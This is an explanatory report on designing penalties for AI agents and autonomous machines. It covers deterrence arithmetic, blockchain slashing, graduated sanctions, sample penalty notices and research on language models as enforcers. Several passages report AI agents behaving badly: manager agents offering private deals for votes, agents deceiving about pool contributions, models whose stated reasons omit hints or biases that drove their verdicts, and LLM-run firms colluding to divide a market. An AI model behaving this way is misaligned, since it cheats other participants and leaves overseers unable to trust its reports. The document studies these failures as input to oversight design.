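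*CATS* reduces the harm from a wrong accusation by limiting the consequences of distrust. Other vehicles don't act on a distrusted vehicle's messages, but they still use them to check other reports and to vote on whether those reports are true. The system writes each vehicle's trust level into certificates that last at most 24 hours, so a corrected score can replace a wrong one within a day. When a mistake does so little harm, an authority can act on weaker evidence than it would need for revocation.

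## Setting the penalty and deciding who bears it

A wrong accusation does more harm when the penalty is larger. An enforcer could limit that harm by keeping penalties small, but some agents would then gain more from breaking the rules than they would lose in penalties.

### The smallest penalty that deters

Suppose an agent can gain g in each period by breaking a rule. The enforcer punishes an agent that breaks the rule with probability p and, by mistake, punishes one that keeps it with probability q. Each penalty costs F. On average, the agent gets g − pF if it breaks the rule and −qF if it obeys. If p is greater than q, obeying pays at least as well when

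$$-qF \ge g - pF \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad F \ge \frac{g}{p-q}$$

With g = 50, p = 0.10 and q = 0.02, the penalty must be at least 50/0.08 = 625. If the enforcer never punished innocent agents, 500 would be enough. The 2% error rate raises the minimum penalty by a quarter because it makes obeying less worthwhile. At a penalty of 625, each agent that obeys also loses an average of 0.02 × 625 = 12.5 per period.

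This loss remains even when deterrence works perfectly. If the penalty leads all 10,000 agents in a market to obey, the enforcer still punishes about 200 of them each period, all innocent, and together they lose 125,000.

### Weak detection makes mistakes expensive

The table keeps the gain at 50 and the error rate at 2%, and varies only the share of violators that the enforcer catches.

| Violators punished | Innocent agents punished | Smallest deterrent penalty | Average loss per innocent agent |
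|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 57 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2% | 104 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 2% | 625 | 12.5 |
| 5% | 2% | 1,667 | 33.3 |
| 3% | 2% | 5,000 | 100 |
| 2% | 2% | No penalty deters | |

When the enforcer catches only 3% of violators, an agent that obeys the rule loses twice as much to mistaken penalties as it could gain by breaking it, so an honest firm with modest profits would do better to leave the market.

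At the smallest deterrent penalty, the average loss of an innocent agent depends on the gain and on the ratio of p to q:

$$qF = \frac{g}{p/q - 1}$$

In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations of agents that report each other, the best score was 7.65, and EscRepVote scored 2.76 against finetuned marketing agents. If each score is treated as the ratio of p, the chance that a guilty agent is penalized, to q, the chance that an innocent one is, then a penalty just large enough to deter a violation that gains 50 would make an innocent agent lose an average of about 7.5 a period at the first score and 28 at the second.

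Demanding stronger evidence can improve the ratio. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers p from 10% to 6% and q from 2% to 0.5%. The average loss falls from 12.5 to 4.5, but the penalty has to rise from 625 to 909, so the fewer innocent agents who are punished each lose more. That larger loss is a reason to demand even stronger evidence, which lets more violators escape and requires a still higher penalty. Better records and synchronised clocks can break this cycle because they help the enforcer catch more violators without punishing more innocent agents.

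Deterrence can also conflict with proportionality, the principle that a penalty should fit the seriousness of the breach. A fine of 625 for a gain of 50 looks excessive, especially to an operator whose agent broke the rule by accident. If a market caps penalties at three times the gain, p − q must be at least one third, so the enforcer has to catch more than 35% of violators. An enforcer that catches 10% must either exceed the cap or accept that some violations will be profitable. It can accept this for minor rules, but for dangerous breaches, designers should look for a way to make the breach impossible instead of relying on deterrence.

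The formula includes the violator's gain but leaves out the harm to others. A car that merges recklessly may save two seconds and put several people at risk. A tiny penalty would cancel that gain, but a penalty proportionate to the danger would be much larger. The formula also assumes that an agent's operator knows the chance of punishment and compares average gains and losses, which is plausible for a company running thousands of agents but less so for a person running one.

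### Fixed, escalating and correlated penalties

A fixed penalty is the same for every breach of a rule. Operators can predict it, and the enforcer needs no information beyond the breach. But a first mistake in ten years gets the same penalty as a tenth breach in one month.

A penalty that escalates with repetition uses an agent's history as further evidence. Suppose the enforcer makes one decision about each agent every week, with a 10% chance of finding a violation if the agent broke the rule (p) and a 2% chance if it obeyed (q). The enforcer imposes a heavy penalty only after the third finding in a year. An agent that breaks the rule every week has a 90% chance of receiving the heavy penalty, and an agent that always obeys has a 9% chance. The violator is therefore about 10 times as likely as the obedient agent to receive the heavy penalty, compared with 5 times as likely if a single finding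 were enough in any one week.

That calculation treats each week's error as independent. A car with a loose antenna may be wrongly flagged every week, so escalation would penalize it most. Escalation also does little against operators that plan one very profitable breach or rename their agents after the second finding.

Correlated penalties grow when many agents fail together. Ethereum applies one in addition to its small first slashing penalty. Let B be the validator's balance, S the total stake of all validators slashed within a window of about 36 days, and T the total stake in the network. The additional penalty is

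$$C = B \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{3S}{T}\right)$$

For example, in a network of one million validators with 32 ETH each, if 39 are slashed, as in Ankr's accident, each loses an additional 32 × 3 × 39/1,000,000, or about 0.004 ETH. If 100,000 are slashed, each loses 9.6 ETH. Each loses all 32 ETH if a third of the network is slashed, which is the minimum in an attack that creates two conflicting final records.

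*Canonical LST* (Bourgoin, Breitman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule on the Tezos blockchain, called adaptive slashing. The penalty for a validator that votes for two conflicting blocks grows with the share of voters that did the same, while the penalty for proposing two conflicting blocks follows a fixed schedule.

These rules make sense for blockchains because a lone double vote is usually an accident, while an attack on the final record needs many validators. But a bug in popular software can make many honest validators fail together, and the rules then impose their heaviest penalties on people who did not choose to attack.

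The problem could be worse for agents built on language models. In *Deliberative Curation*, a design for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, Johnson (2026) points out that agents using the same underlying model don't make independent judgments. Suppose a model update causes a thousand small firms' purchasing agents to break the same market rule on one day. A correlated penalty, which rises with the number of agents that break a rule together, would charge each firm the maximum for a fault that none of them introduced. A market that uses such penalties should therefore treat faults from a common supplier separately from other faults.

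### Starting small and restoring access after repair

The case for graduated penalties comes largely from Elinor Ostrom's research on commons, which are resources that a community shares, such as pastures, forests and irrigation systems. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had managed such resources successfully for generations. They typically gave first offenders a small penalty and kept heavy ones for people who offended repeatedly or did serious harm. A small penalty reminds the offender that others are watching and reassures everyone else that cheats get caught. It also does little damage if the accusation was wrong or the offender faced an emergency.

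Some of these fines were lower than the gain from the breach, which seems to contradict the deterrence formula. But neighbours watched each other closely and caught many offenders, who also lost standing among the people they had to live with. Software agents have no comparable standing to lose, so an enforcer can start with a warning, but the later penalties must be severe and likely enough that an agent doesn't gain from repeated violations.

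Johnson adapts Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions into a sequence of warnings, limits on how often an agent may act, suspended privileges and finally a ban. Coordinated manipulation counts much more towards the next step than poor content, which counts for little. An agent that seems to be malfunctioning goes into quarantine, where its votes carry less weight and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. Quarantine doesn't count as an offence, but it has a time limit, after which an agent that is still malfunctioning faces the ordinary sanctions.

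The difficult part is telling a broken agent from a hostile one. Johnson suggests that random errors indicate a malfunction and that a systematic bias linked to the quality of the content indicates hostility. Either sign could mislead, because a hostile agent can add random errors on purpose and a fault can be regular, like a positioning unit that is always three metres off. Johnson's simulation of 100 agents never used the sanctions, so there is no evidence yet of how well this part of the design works.

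If the cause was a fault, access should return once the operator has repaired it. The enforcer can set a condition, such as passing a calibration test, instead of a date. This gives the owner a reason to make the repair quickly, and other agents don't have to trust a machine merely because a month has passed. In Bourgoin and colleagues' design, Tezos removes a slashed validator from a shared staking pool, and the validator must pass checks of its voting performance and history before the pool considers it again. By contrast, the vehicle design in the opening example requires a repaired car to enrol as if it were new.

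### Whether a language model may choose the penalty

A language model could choose a penalty for each case instead of following a fixed scale. Experiments with economic games give some idea of how models would use this power, but all of the experiments are simulations and most used old models.

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 with 1,017 people. Participants saw how one player had divided 30 points with another. They could then reduce the divider's earnings to zero, at a cost of 0 to 9 of their own 10 points. All four models punished more often than people did.

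People punished more as the division became more unequal, whereas the models' punishment rates jumped between an equal split and a split of 16 to 14, then stayed roughly level up to 20 to 10. The cost of punishing also affected the models' decisions less than people's, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing was more expensive. Asking participants to rate their emotions before deciding increased punishment, and this effect was larger in three of the models than in people. A small change in instructions could therefore make an enforcer harsher.

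Liu and colleagues let models impose only one penalty, the loss of everything, so they tested whether models punish but not how severely. Their results still suggest that these models would be poor at telling minor breaches from serious ones.

Some of the same models look lenient in a different game. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents contributed to a common pool for 15 rounds. Agents could join an institution whose members spent tokens to reward or punish each other. The ratio of punishment to reward ranged from 0.00 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. In a comparable experiment with people, it was 1.66.

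In Liu and colleagues' game, DeepSeek-V3 was stricter than people, but its ratio in the pool game was only 0.05. One likely reason is that participants in Liu and colleagues' game could only punish or accept the division, with no option to reward. The amount of reasoning may also matter. The ratio for o3-mini rose from 0.22 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.88 at the highest, so an operator that changed this setting to save money might also change how often its enforcer punishes.

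Models can also punish the wrong agents. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024. Four agents each received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common pot. They could then spend one token to take three from another agent. The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished agents more for contributing more. The models with 0.5 and 3 billion showed almost no pattern, and the largest, with 32 billion, punished low contributors.

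Punishment did not increase cooperation at any size. In the final round, agents contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less when they could punish than when they couldn't. In the human experiments Teo used for comparison, the option to punish raised contributions by about 12 tokens. Teo treats the choice of targets as a secondary observation that needs replication, partly because it changed a lot when the instructions called the penalty a "fee" or "points" instead.

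A manager with the power to punish seems to do much better in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026). Five agents again contribute to a common pool, but one of them, the manager, can fine or reward the others. Grok 3 agents contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one.

The manager probably accounts for little of the higher cooperation, because agents in the groups with a manager could also talk to each other, unlike those in the groups without one. When Seyedin and colleagues added communication without a manager, Grok 3's cooperation rose from 4.5% to 95%. The results are also noisy. Without a manager or communication, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents contributed in 96% of cases in one experiment and 55.5% in another, although the conditions appear to have been the same.

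Seyedin and colleagues also varied who learned about a punishment. In the transparent version, every agent saw the penalty and the manager's reason. In the anonymous version, the punished agent saw only that it had lost tokens. The table shows how often agents' contributions differed substantially from what they had announced.

| Model | Transparent punishment | Anonymous punishment |
|---|---|---|
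| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Grok 3 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen Plus | 21.4% | 21.7% |

Deception increased clearly in four of the six models. But Seyedin and colleagues ran each setup only five times and report no measure of variation, so increases of two to four percentage points are weak evidence. Enforcers have better reasons than this experiment to tell an operator why a penalty was imposed and by whom.

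A manager that can choose penalties and rewards can also bargain with them. Claude and Qwen offered other agents private deals in exchange for votes even when the manager's job was unpaid. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began doing so when the job came with a salary, and GPT-4o made no such offers in either case. An enforcer should therefore earn nothing from the job or from the fines it imposes.

The newest clearly identified model in these experiments is Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Newer models may judge seriousness better, but the same model has behaved so differently from one game to another that good results in a game would not be enough reason to rely on it. It is safer for people to set the amounts in advance in a published table. A language model can suggest which entry applies, and designers can test it by rewording the same case several times and checking whether the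 suggestion changes.

### Agents that don't notice a penalty

The deterrence formula assumes that whoever decides to break the rule will bear the penalty. Many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent punished in one round may have no record of it in the next. Johnson concludes that the system itself has to enforce a sanction, for example by accepting only ten messages an hour from the agent. Such a limit reduces harm whether or not the agent has a record of it. Johnson would also let agents and operators look up an agent's current status, so an agent that checks before acting can take earlier penalties into account even without memory.

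*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 3,315 people in the United States and repeated the study with 244 more. Participants read about harm caused in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a person. They wanted to punish the machines, though less than they wanted to punish the people. Yet on average they doubted that punishment would deter a machine or give it what it deserved, and they opposed letting machines own assets that a court could take. Fining a program to satisfy the wish to punish it may calm the public without making the next violation less likely.

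The penalty has to affect the operator, and banning an agent has little effect on an operator who can replace it. Suppose replacing the agent under a new name costs the operator 20 in fees and lost time. Even a permanent ban is then equivalent to a penalty of 20. At the detection rates used above, it would deter only breaches that gain the operator less than (0.10 − 0.02) × 20 = 1.6 per period.

Johnson's design notifies the operator when an agent reaches the higher sanction levels, so that the operator can pause the agent, fix it and resume. This works best when the operator can fix the cause. A shop that rents a purchasing agent can change the agent's spending limit but can't retrain its model. The enforcer can still charge the shop the penalty, because it chose the agent and is easy to identify. The shop then needs a contract that lets it recover the money from the supplier if the model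 was at fault.

The law is less clear about who must pay when an agent harms someone. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open question whether the party that deploys an agent should be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. They warn that strict liability would discourage the use of agents if operators had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They propose a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person. They are promoting their own design, but the gap they describe is real, because a technical credential can show that an agent had permission to use a system without settling who must pay for what it did there.

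### Deposits and insurance

With a deposit, the enforcer already holds the money and doesn't have to find the operator after a breach. The deposit has to be at least as large as the penalty. In the running example, an operator with 1,000 agents would have to lock up 625,000, which a large company may be able to afford more easily than a start-up. If the market requires only 200 per agent and has no other way to collect, the largest possible penalty is 200. The enforcer would then need p − q to be at least 25% to deter a gain of 50.

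The deposit may also belong to someone other than the violator. In Bourgoin and colleagues' design for Tezos, people put money into a common pool, and the software distributes it among validators. Each person receives tokens worth a share of the pool:

$$R = \frac{L}{S}$$

Each token is worth the amount in the pool divided by the number of tokens. If the pool holds 1,000,000 tez (the network's currency) and a slashed validator loses 10,000 of them, every token loses 1% of its value. Money that people have already asked to withdraw can lose the same percentage while they wait for it.

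Sharing the loss protects each person from ruin, but they did not choose the validator and could not have prevented its offence. Their losses put little pressure on the validator, so that pressure has to come from the risk of losing its own money and from its removal from the pool.

Insurance also weakens the deterrent effect of fines. If an insurer pays 80% of every fine, a fine of 625 costs the operator only 125, and the enforcer would have to raise it to 3,125 to restore the original deterrent. Premiums that rise after each violation can restore some of the deterrent, provided the insurer learns about violations.

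A market can separate compensation from penalties. Compensation goes to whoever suffered the loss, and insuring it is useful because victims get paid even if the operator has no money. The penalty is meant to change the operator's behaviour, so the operator should pay it from its own funds. Insurance against false punishment would not weaken deterrence if the insurer paid only after a reviewer had found the operator innocent. In the example, the insurer would have to charge at least 12.5 a period for each agent to cover its costs, and honest operators could see from that figure what the enforcer's errors cost them.

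### Driverless cars in California

Penalty systems designed for human offenders can fail when a car drives itself. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver.

A state law, Assembly Bill 1777, addresses this gap. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a car break a traffic rule in autonomous mode can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The notice carries no fine. The manufacturer must pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, normally within 72 hours, and the department can consider it when supervising the company's permit. The law places any penalty on the manufacturer, but the punishment is not automated, because a human officer makes the accusation and a public authority decides what follows.

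A single notice does the company little harm. The deterrent is the chance that the department will restrict the fleet after several notices or one serious incident. The department had used such powers before the new law. In August 2023 it asked the robotaxi company Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet while it investigated recent incidents, and Cruise agreed. In October, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck, the department suspended the company's driverless permits.

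The suspension applied to every driverless car in the fleet, including those that had never been in an accident. Suspending them all is reasonable when the cars share faulty software, as the delivery vans did in the earlier example, but passengers lose a service they may depend on. Reducing the fleet or the area it serves can put pressure on the company while keeping some of the service running.

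### Penalties that don't create a hazard

A penalty for a robot must also be safe when it takes effect. If an enforcer cuts the power to an arm that is lifting a crate, the arm may drop it. A delivery van that stops in a motorway lane puts other drivers at risk, and a drone that loses permission to fly mid-flight still needs somewhere to land. Even when the aim is containment, stopping a machine is right only if that is safer than letting it continue. The enforcer can delay a penalty until the machine has finished or handed over its task and moved to a safe place.

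The enforcer should also not restrict safety functions. It can take away a warehouse robot's priority at crossings, but not its access to warnings about people in the aisle. Even a mild penalty can be dangerous in some circumstances. Moving a robot to the back of the charging queue is harmless if its battery is half full, but a robot with 3% left may run out of power and block a fire exit, so this penalty needs an exception for robots below a minimum charge.

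Fines, lost future orders and extra inspections are usually safer because they don't interfere with a movement already under way. Yan and colleagues use measures like these in a case study of myJoghurt, a laboratory plant that bottles liquids such as yoghurt and milk. One agent controls each filling station, another estimates the flow rate through its valve, and a third assigns orders to the stations. A thick liquid or a clogged valve can make the flow estimate wrong, so the bottle gets too much or too little.

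| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| The valve agent's performance score falls below a threshold | It must adjust its estimate of the flow rate |
| The valve agent causes three violations in a row | It must start the valve's self-cleaning procedure |
| The station's performance score falls below a threshold | The plant lowers the station's standing |
| The station causes five violations in a row | The plant stops giving it orders and calls for a manual repair |

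The system assesses a bottle only after the station has filled it, so none of these measures interrupts filling. The first two are meant to correct the likely cause, and the heavier ones apply only after repeated failures. Although Yan and colleagues call all of them sanctions, recalibrating an estimate or cleaning a valve is closer to maintenance than to punishment.

The list's one serious gap is that it has no rule for giving the station orders again once a technician has fixed it. Yan and colleagues describe the loss of orders as permanent, even though the same five failures also trigger a repair. The plant could run a few test bottles after each repair and readmit the station if it fills them correctly. Yan and colleagues had implemented the system in software but had not yet tried it in the physical plant, so the case study shows that designers can write such rules but not whether the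 rules make filling more accurate.

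## Recording and explaining each punishment

An operator can repair a fault or contest a penalty only if it learns what its agent did, which rule the agent broke and how the enforcer reached its decision. All of this should come from the decision record, which stores the evidence, rule, reasoning steps and penalty for a single case. The enforcer has to write the record while it decides, because an account written after a complaint may describe how the system is supposed to work instead of what it did in that case.

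### Four readers

| Reader | Task | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Punished agent | Stop the breach and work within the restriction | The rule, the restriction, its end and the remedy, in a fixed machine-readable format |
| Operator | Repair the cause or contest the penalty | The evidence in plain words, and how and by when to contest it |
| Reviewer | Decide whether the penalty was right | The full record, including software versions, peer reports and anything in the agent's favour |
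| Auditor | Compare many cases | All records in the same format, including cases that ended without a penalty |

One document can't serve all four readers. The full record may contain a competitor's prices or the accusing agent's identity, and a reviewer should see these but the operator perhaps should not. The auditor needs the cases that ended without a penalty because the false positive rate depends on how many rule-abiding agents the enforcer did not punish.

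### A sample notice

In this invented example, a trading agent withdrew offers so quickly that other agents could not rely on the prices they saw. The notice goes to the operator, and its last row is for the agent.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Notice | N-2026-04417, sent 5 October 2026, 14:05 UTC |
| Agent and operator | alder-trader-3, deployed by Alder Timber Ltd |
| Enforcer | Northgate Exchange, rule engine version 5.1. Responsible person: the head of market operations |
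| Rule | Rule 4.2, in force since 1 September 2026: an agent may withdraw at most 20 signed offers in any 60 seconds |
| What happened | The agent withdrew 31 offers between 14:02:10 and 14:02:58 UTC on 5 October |
| Evidence | 31 withdrawal messages signed with the agent's key, with the exchange's arrival times. Alder can download them from its account until 5 April 2027 |
| What would have changed the result | 20 or fewer withdrawals in the same 60 seconds would have brought no penalty |
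| Earlier breaches counted | None |
| How the exchange decided | Automatically. No person has reviewed the case, and no other agent reported it |
| Penalty | No new offers for 24 hours, from 7 October, 14:00 UTC, to 8 October, 14:00 UTC. Existing orders continue |
| Until then | The exchange blocks any withdrawal above the limit |
| Remedy | Correct the agent's withdrawal setting. Access returns automatically when the suspension ends |
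| How to contest | Reply through the account by 7 October, 12:00 UTC, and the suspension waits until a person has decided. Alder can also complain within six months, use an independent dispute body or go to court |
| For the agent | rule=4.2; limit=20; counted=31; status=suspension_pending; blocked=new_offers; from=2026-10-07T14:00Z; until=2026-10-08T14:00Z |

Alder can compare the 31 messages with its own logs. If its agent never sent them, someone may have stolen the key, and Alder knows what to contest. The breach can be proved and the rule is precise, but a suspension isn't fully reversible, so the penalty is provisional and starts two days later. Blocking excess withdrawals in the meantime counts as containment.

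### When a rule engine decides

A rule engine is a program that applies fixed rules to recorded facts. It can give a complete explanation by listing the rule, the evidence and the threshold, because it uses nothing else. Anyone with the record can apply the rule again and check the result.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a prototype that controls whether an agent may take a risky action, such as releasing new software. A designer could treat "suspend this agent" as a risky action too. The agent declares its proposed action and receives a random identifier for the request. It then collects signed statements from independent sources, each with that identifier and an expiry time. One source might certify that tests cover 94.2% of the new code, when the rule requires 80%. A central program, which refuses requests by default, checks the signatures, identifiers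 and expiry times, makes sure that no statement is missing, and applies the rule.

Each decision goes into a log in which every entry depends on a cryptographic fingerprint of earlier entries. If someone changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. An enforcer that holds the only copy could still recompute all the fingerprints, so it should regularly give the latest one to an outsider. The log also won't show cases that nobody entered. Salfeld-Nebgen adds that a signed statement can still be false, and that applying a rule correctly doesn't make it a good rule.

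A fixed rule can also depend on a number that nobody can interpret. If the only explanation for blacklisting a car is "Trust score 0.19, threshold 0.2", its owner can't tell why the score fell. The explanation has to include the events that lowered the score.

### When a learned policy decides

Some enforcers, like the classifier in the berry game, learn their behaviour through training and have no written rule to cite. One remedy is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the facts that would have changed the verdict, such as "There would have been no penalty if the gap had been 2 metres."

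A true counterfactual can still mislead. Suppose a trained system has learned to penalise any merge in which the gap in metres is less than a tenth of the closing speed in kilometres per hour. It penalises a car that merges with a gap of 1.2 metres at a closing speed of 20. A gap of 2 metres would have avoided the penalty, but so would a closing speed of 12, and the enforcer chooses which to mention. If the operator programs its fleet to leave 2 metres, a car closing at 30 will still get a penalty, because it needs 3. Real systems use many more inputs, so many more counterfactuals are possible.

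Another remedy is to fit a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, to the trained system's decisions. The usual measure is how often the two agree, which can hide serious errors when penalties are rare. Suppose the trained system penalises 40 merges out of 1,000, and the rule "penalise gaps under 1 metre" penalises 20 of those 40 and no others. The rule agrees with the trained system in 98% of cases but misses half of the penalties. An enforcer that uses a simpler model should publish how many of the penalties the model reproduces, and should not send the model as the explanation for a case where the two disagree.

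### When a language model gives the reasons

A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any verdict. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what drove the decision. A common test is to add a hint to a question, find the cases where the hint changes the answer, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download), with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases where it had changed their answer. Young cites earlier results of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The figures depend partly on the scoring method. Three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

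For a penalty notice, the difference between private reasoning and the final answer matters most. A keyword count found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but part of the gap may simply be because answers are shorter. The count also doesn't distinguish between mentioning a hint and admitting to relying on it. Whatever the cause of the gap, an operator who receives only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

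How a model receives evidence also affects how often its reasoning records the use of that evidence. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. The information came in the user's message or through a tool, and as a summary or raw material such as emails. Among answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to do so. All 15 models recorded this less often when the information came through a tool, and less often when it came as raw material. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

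An enforcer's evidence would mostly be raw logs that arrive through tools, which is the worst of these conditions. Instructions didn't reliably help. Asking models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between message and tool in only seven of the 15, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. The experiment concerned user preferences, though, and nobody has shown that the same gaps appear when a model judges accusations.

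Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, studied models in a role closer to an enforcer's. Six older models chose the better of two texts and gave a reason. The researchers attached invented labels to the texts, then swapped them. GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 30 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025 and the other 1950 than when the dates were reversed, but it never mentioned dates in its reasons. On creative writing, swapping labels that described the writers as educated or uneducated moved Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 points, and it mentioned education in 13% of its reasons.

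Besides omitting factors that influenced a choice, a model's reasons can cite factors that had little effect. On factual answers, the same Qwen model mentioned the authors' ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, although swapping the ethnicity labels hardly changed its choices.

The evidence isn't all negative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answer to a similar case. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

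$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an observer predicts 70% of a model's answers correctly without its explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped observers more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

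But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers, themselves language models, predicted the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An operator punished under such a principle couldn't tell from one notice that the enforcer applies it inconsistently.

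It may help to have a model record its evidence before it gives a verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small models to compare pairs of summaries that had the same content but false labels about who wrote them, and then revealed the true labels. Models that gave a verdict immediately went on to reverse it in 76% to 85% of cases. Going through a list of criteria first made almost no difference. When the models first had to quote their evidence, and then score the summaries from those quotations alone without editing them, they reversed only 5% to 22% of verdicts.

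Part of this improvement probably came from ties. Without any labels, the models that quoted evidence first rated 82% to 94% of the pairs as equal, while the models that decided directly almost never did. An enforcer can similarly find a case "not proven", which should mean no penalty. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals and tested only summaries, so an enforcer that adopts this procedure still has to check its own model.

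### A test that anyone can run

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depends on the model and the task, so published results can't establish whether a particular enforcer's explanations are faithful. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a direct test, which is to change the factor that the model called decisive in its reasoning and see whether the model behaves as that reasoning implies. For a punishment, the test has four steps.

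1. Run the original case several times and record how often the verdict is "penalty".
2. Change the fact that the explanation cites so that the agent no longer breaks the rule. The verdict should change.
3. Restore that fact and change one that the explanation doesn't cite, such as the operator's name. The verdict should stay the same.
4. Compare how often each version leads to a penalty.

In the sample notice, the tester would reduce the withdrawals from 31 to 15 and then, separately, rename Alder Timber. To keep the record consistent with the new count, the tester must also delete 16 withdrawal messages. Mayne and colleagues warn that artificial edits can produce cases that would never occur, and prefer real cases that differ in one or two features. If an explanation cites two breaches and either would justify the penalty, the tester has to remove both before expecting a different verdict.

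A rule engine needs one run for each version. A language model may give different answers to the same input, which is why *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the change that the tester wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of runs that end in a penalty before and after the change, each version needs about

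$$n \approx 7.84 \cdot \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The formula is unreliable for very small numbers, so the first row of the table is rounded up generously.

| Penalties in the original case | Penalties after the change | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10 |
| 90% | 70% | 60 |
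| 90% | 80% | 200 |
| 90% | 85% | 680 |

Ten runs are enough to check that a cited fact matters, because changing it should reverse the verdict almost every time. Checking that the operator's name doesn't matter takes about 200 runs, since even a difference of 10 percentage points would be unfair. If all n runs with the name changed end in a penalty, the true share of other verdicts could still be as high as about 3/n, or 10% after 30 runs.

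An operator can run the test only if the enforcer provides a copy of the system to experiment on, which a reviewer should have anyway. Passing the test shows that the verdict responds to the cited fact and ignores the one other fact the tester changed, but an untested detail may still influence the verdict. If the explanation fails, the enforcer should not give it as the reason for the penalty. For a provable violation, the enforcer can fill in the notice from the rule and the evidence, as in the example, without using the model's text.

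### The governance graph

A written rule, a penalty table and a log work better if nobody can depart from them unnoticed. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the theory of a structure for this, called a governance graph. The graph defines who can act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how the system records and reviews evidence. In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built and tested one.

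Their system has three parts. The first is a manifest, a public file that lists every status an agent can have, every permitted change of status, and the penalties. An agent starts as "active" and can move to "warning", "fined" and "suspended". The file also defines how an agent can return to better standing, for example when a warning expires or when good conduct earns a credit against a fine. Nobody can change the file during a run.

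The second part is an engine with a detector and a separate controller, neither of which uses a language model. The detector applies fixed thresholds to public market data and opens a case when they indicate a violation. The controller then applies the proposed penalty if the manifest permits it. The third part is an append-only log, so the engine can add entries but not alter old ones. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the manifest, so a reader can tell which version of the rules applied.

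Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this in a simulated market where two firms, run by language models, chose how much of two products to make in each round. The violation was dividing the market, a form of collusion in which each firm concentrates on one product and leaves the other to its rival. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded their levels under ordinary competition.

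The experiment compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules, and in the second, their instructions banned collusion but set no penalties. The third used the governance graph, with fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit and a minimum fine of 200 dollars. Each regime had 90 runs, spread over GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three possible pairings of them.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
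|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph reduced the average score in all six combinations of models. The written ban had little effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The engine issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also refused 244 suspension requests because the evidence had not persisted long enough.

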